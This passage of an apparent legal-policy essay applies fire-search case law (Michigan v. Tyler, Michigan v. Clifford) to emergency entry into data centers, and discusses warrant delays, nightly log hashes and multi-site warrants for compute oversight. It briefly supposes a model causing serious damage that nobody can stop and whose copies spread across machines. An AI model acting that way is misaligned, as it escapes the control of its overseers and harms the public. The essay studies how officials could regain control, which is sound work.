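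If a model were causing serious damage and nobody could stop it, officials could almost certainly enter the data center without a warrant, just as firefighters can enter a burning building under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Michigan v. Tyler* (1978). Officials could cut the network connections and the power, and seize any evidence in plain view while doing so.

They could also stay for a reasonable time to find the cause. In *Tyler*, the Court allowed this because the danger might return (for example, through faulty wiring), evidence might disappear, and a quick investigation would interfere less with the owner. All three reasons apply here. Another copy of the model might still be running, and cutting the power erases any data held only in the chips' working memory. The Court added that a fire in a large building may justify a longer stay than one in a single home, so officials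 could probably stay longer if the model had spread across many machines.

If officials came back two weeks later to study how the developer had trained the model, they would need an administrative warrant. The Court in *Tyler* threw out evidence from visits that began more than three weeks after the fire. It said a judge deciding whether to allow a later visit might consider how often officials had already entered, how much time had passed and whether the owner was still using the building. In *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), the Court refused to exempt all investigations into the cause of fires from the warrant requirement.

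It may be harder to tell when a model emergency is over than when a fire is out, because a copy could remain on a machine that nobody has checked. Officials should be able to name the machines they still need to examine and explain why each might hold a copy. A general worry that the model is capable of harm would not be enough, because that could be true even when there is no emergency. Officials would also have less reason to enter without permission if the operator's staff were able to shut the model down and were doing so.

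### Would a warrant be too slow?

An operator can delete a log or stop a job within minutes. OSHA gives its area offices 48 hours to send the details of a warrant request to the agency's lawyers, and it normally begins an inspection within 24 hours of receiving the warrant. If the judge took a day, about four days could pass between the operator's refusal and the inspectors' entry.

Four days is long enough to destroy evidence, but short compared with a large training run. Site 17 needs about 145 days to perform 10^26 operations, so it completes less than 3 percent of them in four days. Removing thousands of chips in that time would leave shipping records, empty racks or witnesses.

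Getting the warrant before the first visit would avoid most of the delay and keep the inspection a surprise. The warrant could also order the operator to preserve its logs from that moment.

The law could protect the logs even earlier by having the operator send the office a hash of each day's logs every night. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and editing the file changes the code. The hash would reveal nothing about the tenants' work, but the office could later use it to check whether the operator had altered the logs. If a log was missing, the operator would be in breach of its duty to keep it, and the hours it covered would count as unexplained in the compute accounting.

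Moving a job to another site is a harder problem. Judges can generally authorize searches only within their districts, so the office might need warrants from several judges for linked sites in different states. It could apply for them on the same day and inspect the sites at the same time. Congress could make this easier by letting one judge issue warrants for a group of linked sites.

Warrants would be too slow to catch a violation that lasts only an hour, such as an unauthorized test of a dangerous model. But inspectors who didn't need a warrant would usually miss it too, because they would still have to learn of the test and travel to the site. For violations that short, the office would have to rely on tamper-evident logs and people inside the company.
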